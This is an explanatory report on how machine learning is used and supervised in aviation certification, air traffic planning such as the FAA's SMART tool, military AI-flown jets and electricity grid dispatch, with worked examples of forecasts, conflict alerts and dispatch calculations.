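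A second proposal would apply this framework to individual fields. This is a large task, since EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* lists 17 regulations or regulatory frameworks to amend, from aircraft design to ground handling. Aviación al Día reported that EASA planned the second proposal for 2026, but in September 2026 EASA's own list of recent work included the first proposal and not the second.

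The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that human operators must remain the only decision-makers and that systems whose reasoning nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical use. Taken literally, the first demand would rule out a learned system that acts under supervision, even though conventional autopilots already do so. The association's argument is stronger when applied to accident investigation. After the MAX crashes, engineers could read the rule that had moved the stabiliser and correct it, whereas a neural network's weights would not have explained its actions in that way.

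On 3 June 2026, EASA released a draft of its concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, that goes beyond the November proposal. EASA says the draft adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error towards a higher score), AI based on written knowledge, and Level 3 advanced automation. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog post on the draft's opening chapters, describes a "net safety benefit" rule that would let EASA reduce the required assurance by one level for a system that clearly made flying safer overall, except where a failure would be catastrophic. A useful warning system that sometimes misses a hazard would benefit from such a rule, but the applicant would need good evidence of the safety benefit before the system had flown much.

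The industry standard for machine learning in aviation also appears to be unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards in the United States and Europe, have a joint committee working on it, and it is called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. In March 2024, EASA described the committee's work as under way, and the agency's September 2026 summary doesn't mention a finished standard.

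The FAA has moved more cautiously. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, it favours introducing AI gradually, starting with low-risk uses, and relies on existing safety requirements and industry standards. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It also advises against describing AI as if it were a person, so that responsibility stays with its designers and users. The two regulators work together. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* lists the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon as members of the group that helped develop EASA's proposal.

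### Has a regulator approved a learned function?

No public source confirms whether any regulator has approved a machine-learning function for a safety-critical role on a civil aircraft, but the best recent evidence suggests that none has. In September 2026, EASA listed assistance to aircrew among the applications that industry was "already" exploring, and named no approved product.

EASA has also said that certification projects already use its concept papers through special conditions. Companies have therefore applied for certification, though this does not show that any has received it. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first applications within 12 months. The first might be a system that warns of a runway overrun, followed by one that detects other aircraft. Both would normally advise the pilot, so approval would not mean that a learned model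 was flying the aircraft.

More powerful systems seem further away. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for systems that act under human oversight, and none before 2050 for systems that nobody can override. These dates are forecasts, and a small advisory function could be approved much sooner with little publicity.

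### Civil demonstrations

A vision-based landing system replaces the radio beams with a camera. Typically a network finds the edges or corners of the runway in the image, and ordinary geometry turns them into a position. If a runway is $W$ metres wide and appears $w$ pixels wide to a camera with a focal length of $f$ pixels, its distance is roughly

$$d = \frac{fW}{w}$$

With $f$ at 2,000 pixels, a 45-metre runway that appears 30 pixels wide is 3,000 metres away. If the network measures 31 pixels, the estimated distance falls by almost 100 metres. At 300 metres the runway appears 300 pixels wide, and the same one-pixel error changes the estimate by only a metre. Small errors therefore affect the estimate most when the aircraft is far from the runway and still has time to correct them. Mistaking a road or taxiway for the runway would be worse, and more precise measurement wouldn't prevent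 it.

Airbus tested this on an A350-1000 airliner, which made eight automatic take-offs at Toulouse in December 2019 using camera images instead of radio beams, with two pilots and three engineers on board. By mid-2020 Airbus had made more than 500 flights for the project, about 450 of them only to collect video. It tested the automatic functions on six flights, each with five take-offs and landings. Those 30 landings are enough to show that the method can work, but far too few to measure rare failures. Airbus has kept developing the idea at Acubed, its Silicon Valley unit. A speaker at the Flight Test Safety Committee's session *Vision Based Landing System A Key Technology for Safe Autonomous Commercial Flight* said he was the only pilot on a team there with 40 software engineers.

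The Swiss company Daedalean worked on aids for pilots of smaller aircraft, including landing guidance and the detection of other aircraft by camera. In a test that Dubois illustrates, its landing guidance appeared on a tablet in the cockpit of a small jet. The pilot could ignore it, so the system was advisory in this test. EASA used Daedalean's landing guidance and an automatic taxiing system from Boeing as worked examples for its own guidance. It says the applicants had applied that guidance only partially, so the examples weren't approvals. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that developers were again demonstrating tools for cockpit decisions at EASA's conference in Cologne in September 2026.

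### Fighters with AI agents

Military test pilots have let learned models do much more. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified to imitate other aircraft. Developers in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, trained software agents in simulators by reinforcement learning, then loaded them onto the X-62A. The agents first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 they flew it in mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour.

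The agents steered the aircraft, but with several safeguards. Safety pilots on board could switch the agents off, but reported that they never had to during the dogfights. The X-62A's own software can also disengage an experimental controller that exceeds set limits. The agents had to obey the Air Force's training rules, such as minimum distances between aircraft, and no one fired a weapon. The team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during 21 test flights, so the system was still in development. DARPA didn't publish who won, so outsiders can't compare the agents with human pilots.

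Saab and the German company Helsing tested an AI agent called Centaur on a Swedish Gripen E fighter between 28 May and 3 June 2025. It flew three exercises in long-range combat, in which pilots rely on radar and may never see the other aircraft. On the third flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D. Centaur manoeuvred the Gripen E under supervision, but only advised the pilot when to fire a simulated missile. The pilot could take back control. The Gripen E keeps its flight-critical software separate from its mission software, so Saab could add the agent without rewriting the basic flight controls.

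These flights are good evidence that a learned agent can control a fast jet through difficult manoeuvres, but they are much weaker evidence about airliners. The test teams used reserved airspace, specially trained pilots with ejection seats, and permission for individual experiments. An airline would need approval for thousands of routine flights a day with passengers on board, including flights in the rare conditions that a test team can avoid by staying on the ground.

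### Maintenance predictions

Machine learning models are easier to introduce in maintenance, because an engineer has time to check their output before acting on it. EASA lists predictive maintenance among the applications industry is already exploring, and its 2024 guidance includes a worked example of finding damage in X-ray, ultrasonic and thermal images.

A common method is to predict how a healthy part would behave and compare that with measurements from the actual part. For an engine, a model might estimate the exhaust temperature from the thrust, altitude and outside air. If the measured temperature is 5 degrees above the estimate one month and 20 degrees above it three months later, the engine is probably wearing out, even if both readings are within the permitted limits. The software alerts an engineer, who can order an inspection, schedule a repair or decide that the temperature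 sensor is faulty.

The airline also has to choose how certain the warning must be. Suppose replacing a valve at the main base costs $20,000, and a failure elsewhere costs $100,000 in repairs and delays. If the valve's remaining life has little value, early replacement saves money on average once the chance of failure before the next visit exceeds 20%. The airline could therefore save money even if nearly four in five of the replaced valves would have lasted until the next visit.

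If the model misses a fault, the normal inspection schedule still applies, so the aircraft needn't be less safe than it was without the model. An error can reduce safety when a model helps set the schedule. Another worked example in EASA's 2024 guidance is corrosion control through "usage-driven inspections", which are timed according to how each aircraft has flown. If the model wrongly predicts little corrosion, an engineer may inspect the aircraft later than under a fixed schedule.

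EASA requires formal qualification for a tool if a safety-related task depends on its unverified output, but may not require it if someone fully and independently verifies that output. Software that marks possible cracks on X-ray images might not need qualification if an inspector examines every image, but could need it if the inspector sees only the images it has marked.

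## Air traffic planning and control

Air traffic managers plan hours or days ahead so that no airport or stretch of sky receives more flights than it can handle, while controllers keep aircraft apart minute by minute. A manager who doubts a forecast usually has time to ask a colleague or wait for the next one, but a controller may have only about a minute to decide whether to trust an alert.

### Planning the day's traffic

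The FAA's Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, plans air traffic for the whole United States. Its specialists work with airlines and local controllers to deal with bad weather, closed runways and other constraints, according to FLYING's *FAA Opens High-Tech ATC Command Center*.

Suppose a storm will cut an airport's capacity to 24 landings between 5pm and 6pm, when airlines have scheduled 34. In the next hour, capacity returns to 36 and airlines have scheduled 28. If $Q_k$ is the number of flights already waiting when hour $k$ begins, $D_k$ the number of new arrivals and $C_k$ the capacity, then

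$$Q_{k+1} = \max(0,\; Q_k + D_k - C_k)$$

Ten flights are still waiting at 6pm and two at 7pm. They can circle near the airport, burning fuel, or wait on the ground before they leave. In a ground delay programme, the Command Center holds them on the ground, and software gives each a later departure time, broadly in the order of the original schedule.

That allocation follows written rules, but its value depends on the forecast. If the storm misses the airport, ten flights will have waited unnecessarily. If it lasts an hour longer than expected, 14 flights will be waiting at 7pm instead of two. Improving the forecasts is therefore the obvious use for machine learning in this job.

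### Keeping aircraft apart

At cruising height, controllers normally keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. They do this by issuing clearances, which authorise a pilot to follow a route, change altitude, take off or land.

A conflict alert backs them up. In its basic form, the software assumes that both aircraft will continue in a straight line at their present speed. If $r$ is the position of one aircraft relative to the other and $v$ its relative velocity, they will be closest after a time

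$$t^* = -\frac{r \cdot v}{|v|^2}$$

and their distance will then be $|r + v\,t^*|$. Take two aircraft at the same altitude, flying towards each other at 480 knots on parallel tracks 3 miles apart. If they have 24 miles to go before they pass, they will be closest in 90 seconds and will break the 5-mile limit in 75. Engineers choose the limit and how far ahead the software looks, typically about two minutes, so this is conventional automation.

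The straight-line assumption also causes false alarms. If an aircraft is climbing to level off 1,000 feet below another, a simple projection shows it passing through the other's altitude. Some versions avoid this by using the altitude the controller has cleared the aircraft to.

A conflict alert is advisory, and if nobody responds, both aircraft stay on course. An alert went unanswered before the Überlingen collision in 2002. Maintenance work had disabled the visual alert at the Zurich control centre, and nobody there noticed the audible one, which sounded about half a minute before the collision. The last safeguard is the collision-avoidance unit on each aircraft, described in the previous section.

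Arrival sequencing also works by rules. The software estimates when each aircraft could reach the runway, puts the aircraft in order and adds the required gaps. If $E_i$ is the estimated time for aircraft $i$ and $g_i$ the gap it needs behind the one in front, its scheduled time is

$$S_i = \max(E_i,\; S_{i-1} + g_i)$$

If three aircraft could land at 12.00, 12.01 and 12.02 but must be two minutes apart, they get slots at 12.00, 12.02 and 12.04. Controllers then slow or turn the second and third aircraft to meet their slots. A learned model could improve the estimated landing times $E_i$ without changing the rule for assigning slots or the controller's role.

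### What SMART forecasts

The FAA's new planning platform is called SMART, short for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories. On 22 June 2026 the government announced a contract for it with Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company that had already built route-planning software for Alaska Airlines and other carriers. The contract is worth about $875 million over 12 years. That sum also covers a replacement for the Command Center's old traffic system, according to ExecutiveGov, though news reports often give it as the price of SMART. SMART is an enhancement within that replacement, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026).

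SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and the number of controllers on duty. It uses them to predict where traffic will flow, how much each airport and region can handle, and where the two won't match. It then recommends routes and departure times. The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* calls it a planning layer that works alongside existing systems.

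The FAA describes planning hours, days or weeks ahead. Before the launch, officials hoped to predict conditions up to six months ahead and planned to start with airspace at 24,000 feet and above, according to Daleo in *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*. A forecast that far ahead could help with airline schedules, but nobody can predict a storm on a particular afternoon six months away.

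Johnsson (2026), in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*, reported that Democrats on the House transportation committee feared SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". "Hallucinate" usually describes language models writing fluent falsehoods. SMART uses predictive machine learning, not generative AI, according to Davis in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*. It is therefore unlikely to invent a runway closure, but it could still be badly wrong about how fast a storm will move. The FAA doesn't appear to have published SMART's forecast errors.

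### From a forecast to a changed flight

FAA specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the platform's output and send recommendations to the Command Center. The Command Center passes them to the facility responsible for the affected airspace, where local managers decide whether to act on them (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*). If the managers agree, the recommendation goes to the airline, which can also accept or decline it (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026, *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool*).

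In the storm example, SMART might recommend that a flight due to land at 5.20pm leave 50 minutes late and land at 6.10pm. If everyone agreed, the new departure time would go into the flight's plan. Controllers would then clear the aircraft for take-off and separate it from other traffic as usual. SMART is an advisory system because its recommendations take effect only if they are accepted. If a local manager didn't respond, the flight would presumably keep its old time.

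The individual cases the government has publicised are route changes. In one, a flight with more than 200 people on board had filed a plan from Charlotte to Philadelphia as severe weather developed. SMART recommended a different route around the storm, which cut more than 30 minutes and 219 nautical miles from the plan, according to Jordan, in *FAA taps AI to ease air traffic jams for Charlotte's airport*. The two airports are only about 390 nautical miles apart, so the original plan must have included a very long detour. The saving is plausible, but it is measured against that detour rather than a normal flight.

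### "Always going to be a human"

SMART began limited operations on 21 September 2026 with flights at Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington, the three main airports around Washington. At the launch, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said, "It's always going to be a human that manages the airspace in America," and FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said that "we are now making those subtle trajectory changes". FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reported both remarks.

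They are compatible if "we" means the FAA's staff and "trajectory" means the path and timing in a flight's plan. SMART can then help change a trajectory without sending anything to the aircraft. Phillip Buckendorf, who runs Air Space Intelligence, was more absolute, saying in an interview carried in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) that "the machine never makes a decision."

His claim is right about authority but leaves out influence. A manager who approves a reroute has probably not worked through 200 data streams to check it, and can't consider a better route that nobody has suggested. The person who accepts the reroute may not be the controller who will handle the flight. In October, lawmakers asked whether controllers could override a recommendation after their local managers had accepted it. Controllers would still direct the aircraft, but a plan that managers and an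 airline have already agreed on is harder to change.

Duffy has described the technology differently to different audiences. He has called it essentially "dumb AI", according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*, but he told newspapers in Dallas and Charlotte that it used "super intelligence".

### Results so far

The FAA extended SMART to the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions in October and to all 22 of its en route centres, which handle traffic between airports, on 10 November. By then, about 180 flights had been rerouted, and the agency credited SMART with saving an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is fewer than four flights a day, out of the roughly 45,000 the FAA handles. Pope attributes all 180 to the Washington area, but AviationPros' *New FAA Artificial-Intelligence Software Is Helping Cut Flight Delays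 at DFW Airport* describes them as flights across the US. The total later passed 200.

The only published acceptance rate comes from Delta, which told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that FAA facilities in the Atlanta area had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations, or 86%, though the period is unclear. Delta also said that 29 of its flights in Atlanta accepted reroutes around weather on 4 November. If the FAA counts reroutes in the same way, that one day accounts for about a seventh of the national total, so staff may use SMART heavily in storms and rarely otherwise.

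An acceptance rate of 86% could mean that the recommendations were good, or that managers didn't check them closely. The recommendations had already passed a review in Washington, so the rate is weak evidence of the quality of SMART's raw output. To judge that output, the FAA would need to record why managers rejected the other eight recommendations and what happened to the flights affected by the ones they accepted.

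The same caution applies to the time savings. AviationPros reports that SMART helped a cargo flight from Tampa reach Dallas-Fort Worth 12 minutes early. Scripps News' *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* reports that a flight from Tampa to Dallas saved 42 minutes. These may be different flights, or the same flight compared with its schedule in the first report and with its filed plan in the second. An average over rerouted flights also omits any delay that the changes caused to other traffic. Before SMART expanded nationwide, the FAA could have compared regions that had it with similar regions that didn't.

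### Objections to the speed of the rollout

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association welcomed the idea of better planning. In April its president, Nick Daniels, said controllers lacked a system to manage the airspace "before the day even begins", according to *FAA SMART airspace tool could demo in September*. But when SMART started, the union said it had played no part in designing, testing or implementing the tool, as WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports.

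On 9 October, more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to pause SMART. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), they wrote that some frontline staff had received only a few days' notice of the launch, or none. They asked whether the FAA had completed its usual safety risk assessment, what training it had given, how it recorded accepted and overridden recommendations, and what would count as success in the planned 90-day evaluation. The FAA expanded SMART nationwide on day 50. Ryan (2026) points out in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that the FAA's announcement didn't address the questions about testing and training.

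Three days later, a failure in the FAA's telecommunications stopped departures across the country for nearly five hours. Bedford told Congress that a contractor's technician had forced through a router change on a faulty fibre line, which flooded a backup line with signals and shut down the network, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). His explanation did not involve SMART, although the timing had looked bad for it and 24 House Democrats had mentioned the failure in a critical letter on 24 November.

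The government's replies have been general. Officials told NewsNation that they had tested SMART in phases and trained employees before expanding it. On 1 December, Bedford told a House subcommittee that the FAA was still validating SMART with airlines and had expanded it because companies wanted to try it on other routes. He said the agency had assigned a safety officer to the project and kept the software separate from the systems that controllers use. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that Bedford didn't name any benchmarks when Representative Hank Johnson asked which ones would show that SMART was ready to expand.

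SMART is separate from controllers' systems, which is a good reason not to fear that a software fault could steer two aircraft together. It can still affect safety, because traffic planning is partly meant to keep controllers from receiving more aircraft than they can handle. The FAA's chief technology officer, Rebecca Guy, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that SMART's better weather information sometimes shows that aircraft can use airspace the older system would have ruled out. If the forecast is too optimistic, pilots will ask to turn away from the storm, and controllers will have to fit them into crowded airspace nearby. So it is reasonable for the critics to demand test results and data on forecast errors, even though SMART controls no aircraft.

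### Cameras in the tower

Controllers in airport towers traditionally watch aircraft through the windows. Heathrow's tower is 87 metres tall, so low cloud can surround the top while pilots on the runway below have a clear view. Controllers then rely on radar to confirm that each aircraft has left the runway, and they leave larger gaps between arrivals, which can reduce the airport's landing capacity by a fifth.

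In 2019 NATS, the UK's main air traffic service, tested a possible remedy with the Canadian company Searidge Technologies. Cameras filmed the runway, and a machine-learning model identified each aircraft in the images, tracked it and signalled when it had left. NATS planned to study more than 50,000 arrivals. Controllers didn't use the signals to manage traffic during the trial. Even in service, the tool would only have advised controllers, who would still have cleared the next aircraft to land.

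The dangerous error would be to signal that the runway was clear while an aircraft was still on it. Even if the model made no such error in 50,000 arrivals, the test would show with 95% confidence only that the error rate was below about one in 17,000. Heathrow has roughly 650 landings a day, so a tool with an error rate just below that limit could produce a false signal about every 26 days if controllers used it for every landing. They would also need radar or another independent check.

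A control tower can use cameras without machine learning. Since 2021, controllers for London City Airport have watched the runway on a wall of screens in Hampshire, about 70 miles away. The FAA is installing its Surface Awareness Initiative, which shows controllers where aircraft and vehicles are on the ground, mainly using signals that the aircraft and vehicles broadcast. The FAA's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Milestone in Air Traffic Control* (2026) announced the 100th of 220 planned installations on 2 September.

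### Project Bluebird

Project Bluebird goes further than any of these tools, because its AI agents do the controller's job. NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter began the five-year research project in 2021. They have built a digital twin, a computer model of part of the airspace over England that reproduces traffic from recorded flights. Two aircraft of the same type may climb at different rates, so the model varies such details at random. This prevents an agent from memorising how each flight will go.

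An agent receives the positions and plans of simulated aircraft and issues instructions to turn, climb, descend or change speed. The simulator moves the aircraft accordingly, and the agent responds to the result. This is closed-loop control, but no real aircraft follows the instructions. One agent, called Mallard, plans ahead using rules rather than machine learning. The researchers have adapted simulator exercises from the training of human controllers and asked experienced instructors to judge how the agents perform. An instructor can notice that a plan is untidy or needlessly risky even when it keeps every aircraft 5 miles apart.

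The project's original goals included trials with live traffic data, in which an agent would work in the background while human controllers handled the flights. These "shadow" trials are safe, but they can't show whether the agent's plan would have worked when the controller chooses differently. If the agent would turn an aircraft left and the controller turns it right, the real traffic develops from the right turn. The researchers have to go back to the simulator to test the left turn, and the result depends on how accurately the simulator models pilots, winds and aircraft.

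No public evidence shows that a learned system issues clearances to real aircraft in routine service, even under a controller's supervision. A learned system would have to handle situations that are rare in the recorded data, such as a radio failure or an emergency descent through busy airspace, and a supervising controller would have to notice a bad clearance before the pilot acted on it. Communication isn't the obstacle, since controllers already send some clearances to cockpits as text.

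## Electricity grids: forecasts, dispatch and control rooms

On many grids, a demand forecast feeds directly into a calculation that produces a new output target for each participating power station every five minutes, and nobody approves the targets individually. Power station operators have less choice about following these targets than airlines have about accepting a new route recommended by the FAA's planning software.

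A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generators and batteries have to supply what customers are using at every moment. Engineers monitor the balance through the frequency of the alternating current, which is 60 cycles a second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe and Australia. Most large generators turn in step with this frequency, which falls as they slow down when customers draw more power than the generators supply, and rises when there is a surplus.

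### How a grid stays in balance

Protective relays act first. If a tree touches a power line, they react within milliseconds, and the line typically loses power in less than a tenth of a second. Other relays measure the grid's frequency and, in Texas, start disconnecting customers when it falls to 59.3 hertz. Conventional automation does this without human approval, even though cutting off homes is among the most drastic steps anyone can take on a grid.

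The frequency can reach such a limit quickly. If a power station fails, the frequency starts to fall at a rate of

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2E}$$

where $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $\Delta P$ the missing power and $E$ the energy stored in the spinning machines. If a 60-hertz grid loses 500 megawatts (MW) and its machines store 200,000 megawatt-seconds, the rate is 0.075 hertz a second. With no response at all, the frequency would reach 59.3 hertz in about nine seconds.

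A governor on each turbine prevents this by admitting more steam, gas or water as the machine slows. With a common setting, a drop of 0.06 hertz raises a generator's output by 2% of its capacity, if it has that much to spare. Governors stop the fall but don't bring the frequency back to 60. Automatic generation control (AGC), a program in the control centre, does that. Every few seconds it calculates how far its area is from balance:

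$$\text{error} = (T - T_0) + \beta\,(f - f_0)$$

$T$ is the power the area is exporting, $T_0$ is the planned exports and $\beta$ is a constant that engineers choose. If the area exports 80 MW less than planned, the frequency is 0.02 hertz low and $\beta$ is 1,000 MW per hertz, the error is −100 MW. AGC then signals generators holding capacity in reserve to produce 100 MW more and measures again, which makes it closed-loop control by a written equation.

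Market dispatch divides most of the demand among generators every few minutes. Operators in control rooms manage the network, for example by switching lines in and out of service. Software helps them by removing each line from a model in turn and calculating the effect on the others. Suppose two parallel lines can carry 1,000 MW each and are carrying 600 MW each. Neither is overloaded, but if one failed, the other would have to carry 1,200 MW, so the operator needs to reduce the flow before either line fails.

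Planning for the next day comes earlier still, because some power stations need many hours to start.

| Timescale | Task | Who or what acts | Where learned models normally fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Relays disconnect faulty equipment | Automatic | None |
| Seconds | Governors and AGC correct the frequency | Automatic | None |
| About five minutes | Dispatch sets targets for generators | Automatic, with operators supervising | Forecasts of demand, wind and sun |
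| Minutes to hours | Operators switch lines and respond to faults | People, using remote controls | Advice, much of it experimental |
| A day or more ahead | Planners and markets choose which plants to start | Software calculates, people review | Forecasts |

### From a forecast to a power station

A short-term demand forecast can be very simple. One common type is a linear regression, such as

$$\hat D_{t+5} = a + b\,D_t + c\,(D_t - D_{t-5})$$

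where $D_t$ is demand now, $D_{t-5}$ is demand five minutes ago and $\hat D_{t+5}$ is the forecast for five minutes ahead. The computer finds the values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ that would have worked best on past data, so this small formula counts as machine learning in the sense used here. If demand is 29,900 MW, it has risen by 100 MW in five minutes, and the fitted values are 0, 1 and 1, the forecast is 30,000 MW.

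The dispatch program then looks for the cheapest way to produce that amount. In Australia, as AER's *State of the energy market 2025* (2025) explains, power stations offer quantities of electricity in different price bands for each five-minute interval. If $g_i$ is the output of plant $i$ and $c_i$ its offer price, the program solves

$$\min \sum_i c_i\,g_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i g_i = \hat D$$

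The dispatch must also stay within the limits of each plant and line. Engineers wrote these equations, and nothing in them is learned from data, but the forecast $\hat D$ sets the total the plants must produce.

Suppose a bank of clouds now covers thousands of rooftop solar panels. Households draw more from the grid, and demand reaches 30,500 MW, so the forecast was 500 MW too low. With three invented groups of plants, the effect on dispatch is as follows:

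| Plants | Offer | Target with the forecast of 30,000 MW | Target with a perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap plants | 29,000 MW at $20 | 29,000 MW | 29,000 MW |
| Gas plant A | 1,200 MW at $40 | 1,000 MW | 1,200 MW |
| Gas plant B | 1,000 MW at $70 | 0 MW | 300 MW |

The program sends the targets electronically, and plant A's control system moves its fuel valves to reach 1,000 MW. Plant B stays idle. No one in the control room chose either outcome. Generators follow the model's output by default, though a forecaster might reasonably describe that output as information for the market. In this arrangement the forecast is part of a supervised system, but the same number in a planner's morning report would be advice.

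There are also too many targets for anyone to check individually. ERCOT manages about 90% of electricity demand in Texas. Its white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) reports that it handles about 1,250 generation units. If every unit received a target in each of the day's 288 five-minute intervals, that would be about 360,000 targets a day. Operators watch the totals, the frequency and the flows on important lines, and intervene when something looks wrong.

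### What corrects the error

The 500 MW shortfall grows by about 100 MW a minute as the clouds spread, which gives AGC time to respond. If generators are holding 400 MW of reserve for AGC, it can cover the first four minutes. The frequency then falls slightly, probably too little for customers to notice, and governors supply the last 100 MW.

Five minutes later the dispatch program runs again with a new forecast, which this time may be too high. The formula adds the latest rise, 600 MW, to current demand of 30,500 MW and forecasts 31,100 MW. If the clouds have stopped spreading and demand stays the same, the forecast is 600 MW too high. An operator who has the weather on another screen can enter a correction before the program runs. This check is useful, but the operator has to notice the problem within minutes, and adjusts only the total without reviewing any plant's target.

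An error of 500 MW in a next-day forecast of 30,000 MW would be unremarkable, at under 2%. The danger is that planners leave a slow-starting plant switched off and can't start it in time. They normally schedule spare capacity for this reason, and they have hours to compare forecasts and change the plan.

In Australia, a neural network was influencing the output of power stations years before the present enthusiasm for AI. In 1997 David Edelman developed a small neural network to forecast demand for TransGrid, a network company in New South Wales. The national market operator, AEMO, later adapted it to forecast demand for five-minute dispatch, according to *Evaluation of Neural Network Models for Australian Energy Market Operators Five Minute* (Hagenbuchner and Tsoi, 2016).

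Hagenbuchner and Tsoi, who reviewed the neural network for the body that makes the market's rules, found that it worked reasonably well in ordinary conditions but couldn't cope with spikes, shocks or customers who changed their consumption in response to prices. AEMO compensated with manual adjustments. The reviewers wanted to replace the network with a more modern one, which could make those adjustments unnecessary. They were machine learning academics and suggested hiring local researchers to build it, so they had some interest in the outcome. Their criticism is still convincing, because a network with no memory of the sequence of events is poorly suited to sudden changes.

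### A surplus of 1,550 MW

On 19 August 2025, a forecasting error had an effect on the real Australian grid similar to the one in the example, but in the opposite direction and three times as large. Many wind and solar farms there submit forecasts of their own output, often through a specialist vendor. After a software update, one vendor's forecasts for 34 plants wrongly fell to zero, according to WattClarity's *AEMO declares Scheduling Error*.

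The dispatch program assumed those wind and solar plants would generate nothing and raised the output of others to fill the gap. But a target of zero doesn't require such a plant to stop unless the program also applies a cap, and it hadn't capped many of them. With the sun still shining and the wind still blowing, they kept generating, which produced a surplus of about 1,550 MW that the program had not accounted for.

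The frequency rose to 50.21 hertz, according to AEMO monitoring reported by WattClarity. It stayed above the normal band, whose upper limit is 50.15 hertz, for about 25 minutes, or roughly five rounds of dispatch (WattClarity's *AEMO incident report released, on Frequency Spike due to Self-Forecast Vendor glitch* (2025)). AEMO returned to its own forecasts for the affected plants. It also raised the reserve available for reducing output from about 210 MW to 400 MW, according to Corbet, in *High level view of some contributing factors to 19 August frequency spike*. The larger reserve covered about a quarter of the surplus.

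The fault would have had the same effect whether the vendor's forecasts came from a neural network or a set of equations. A conventional rule could reject a forecast of zero from dozens of plants in the middle of a sunny day, because it is obviously wrong. It would be much harder to catch a learned model whose forecasts had drifted to 5% too low at every plant.

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, found that wrong input data caused most of the pricing anomalies in its dispatch program, and that some problems could go undetected for more than six months.

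Machine learning can also affect dispatch through the offers that sellers submit. A battery owner has to set a charging price and a discharging price for every interval. Tesla's Autobidder software forecasts prices, partly with machine learning, and submits offers automatically. If the market accepts an offer, the battery charges or discharges without a trader approving that trade. The owner supervises the software and sets its limits, and the grid operator's program selects which offers to accept.

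### What North American operators reported in 2024

The best-known survey of AI in American control rooms is in a white paper that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) published in November 2024. NERC sets reliability standards for the grids of the United States, Canada and part of Mexico. The survey received 47 responses, and 38% of respondents used AI for prediction, or about 18 if everyone answered that question.

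Respondents also rated individual uses on a scale from 0 to 5. Load forecasting, which predicts electricity demand, averaged 2.83. Generating switching orders averaged 1.08, and no respondent had taken it beyond testing. This fits the pattern at airports and in air traffic planning, where learned models usually forecast or flag things and people give the orders.

The difference between the two scores also makes practical sense. A forecaster can compare yesterday's forecast with yesterday's demand every morning, and has years of these comparisons to learn from. A switching order is a list of steps for making equipment safe to work on. To repair a line, staff open the circuit breakers at both ends, open further switches that leave a visible gap, check that the line is dead, and connect it to earth. There are few recorded mistakes in these orders to learn from, and a single mistake can kill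 the crew. For example, earthing the line before disconnecting it causes a short circuit.

One of NERC's examples was forecasting at MISO, which operates the grid across much of the central United States. MISO used neural networks for forecasts seven days ahead, which gave people days to question the results. It used linear regression, a simpler method that statisticians have used for two centuries, for forecasts five minutes ahead, the closest to dispatch. Those five-minute forecasts count as AI under some definitions, including the one in ERCOT's white paper, which lists linear regression as a form of machine learning.

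This ambiguity affects the survey. NERC found that some staff misidentified which of their tools used AI. The 38% figure could be too high if respondents counted conventional software, or too low if they overlooked a regression model inside a forecasting product.

The survey has other weaknesses. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of primary and backup transmission control centres in the United States alone at about 140, so 47 responses leave out much of the industry. Organisations interested in AI may also have been more likely to reply. The averages hide the spread of opinion. A score of 2.83 could mean that most organisations were near the middle, or that about 27 were close to 5 and 20 were at 0. The survey is a good guide to which uses were ahead of others in 2024, but a poor one to how many grids used AI.

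Other work from the same year is similarly cautious. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which describes trials at the operator of the largest US grid, concluded that AI had enormous potential but would take time to deliver it. Marot (2024), in *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks*, drew on a survey of 110 experts and argued that grid operators need to change how they organise research to develop such tools faster without lowering testing and safety standards.

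### Texas in 2025

ERCOT's white paper of August 2025 is more recent and more specific, though it covers only one operator. It describes two forecasting tools in use. One predicts how much energy is left in the grid's batteries, individually and in total. The other predicts the consumption of large customers that can quickly reduce their demand. (Bitcoin mines are the best-known example in Texas.)

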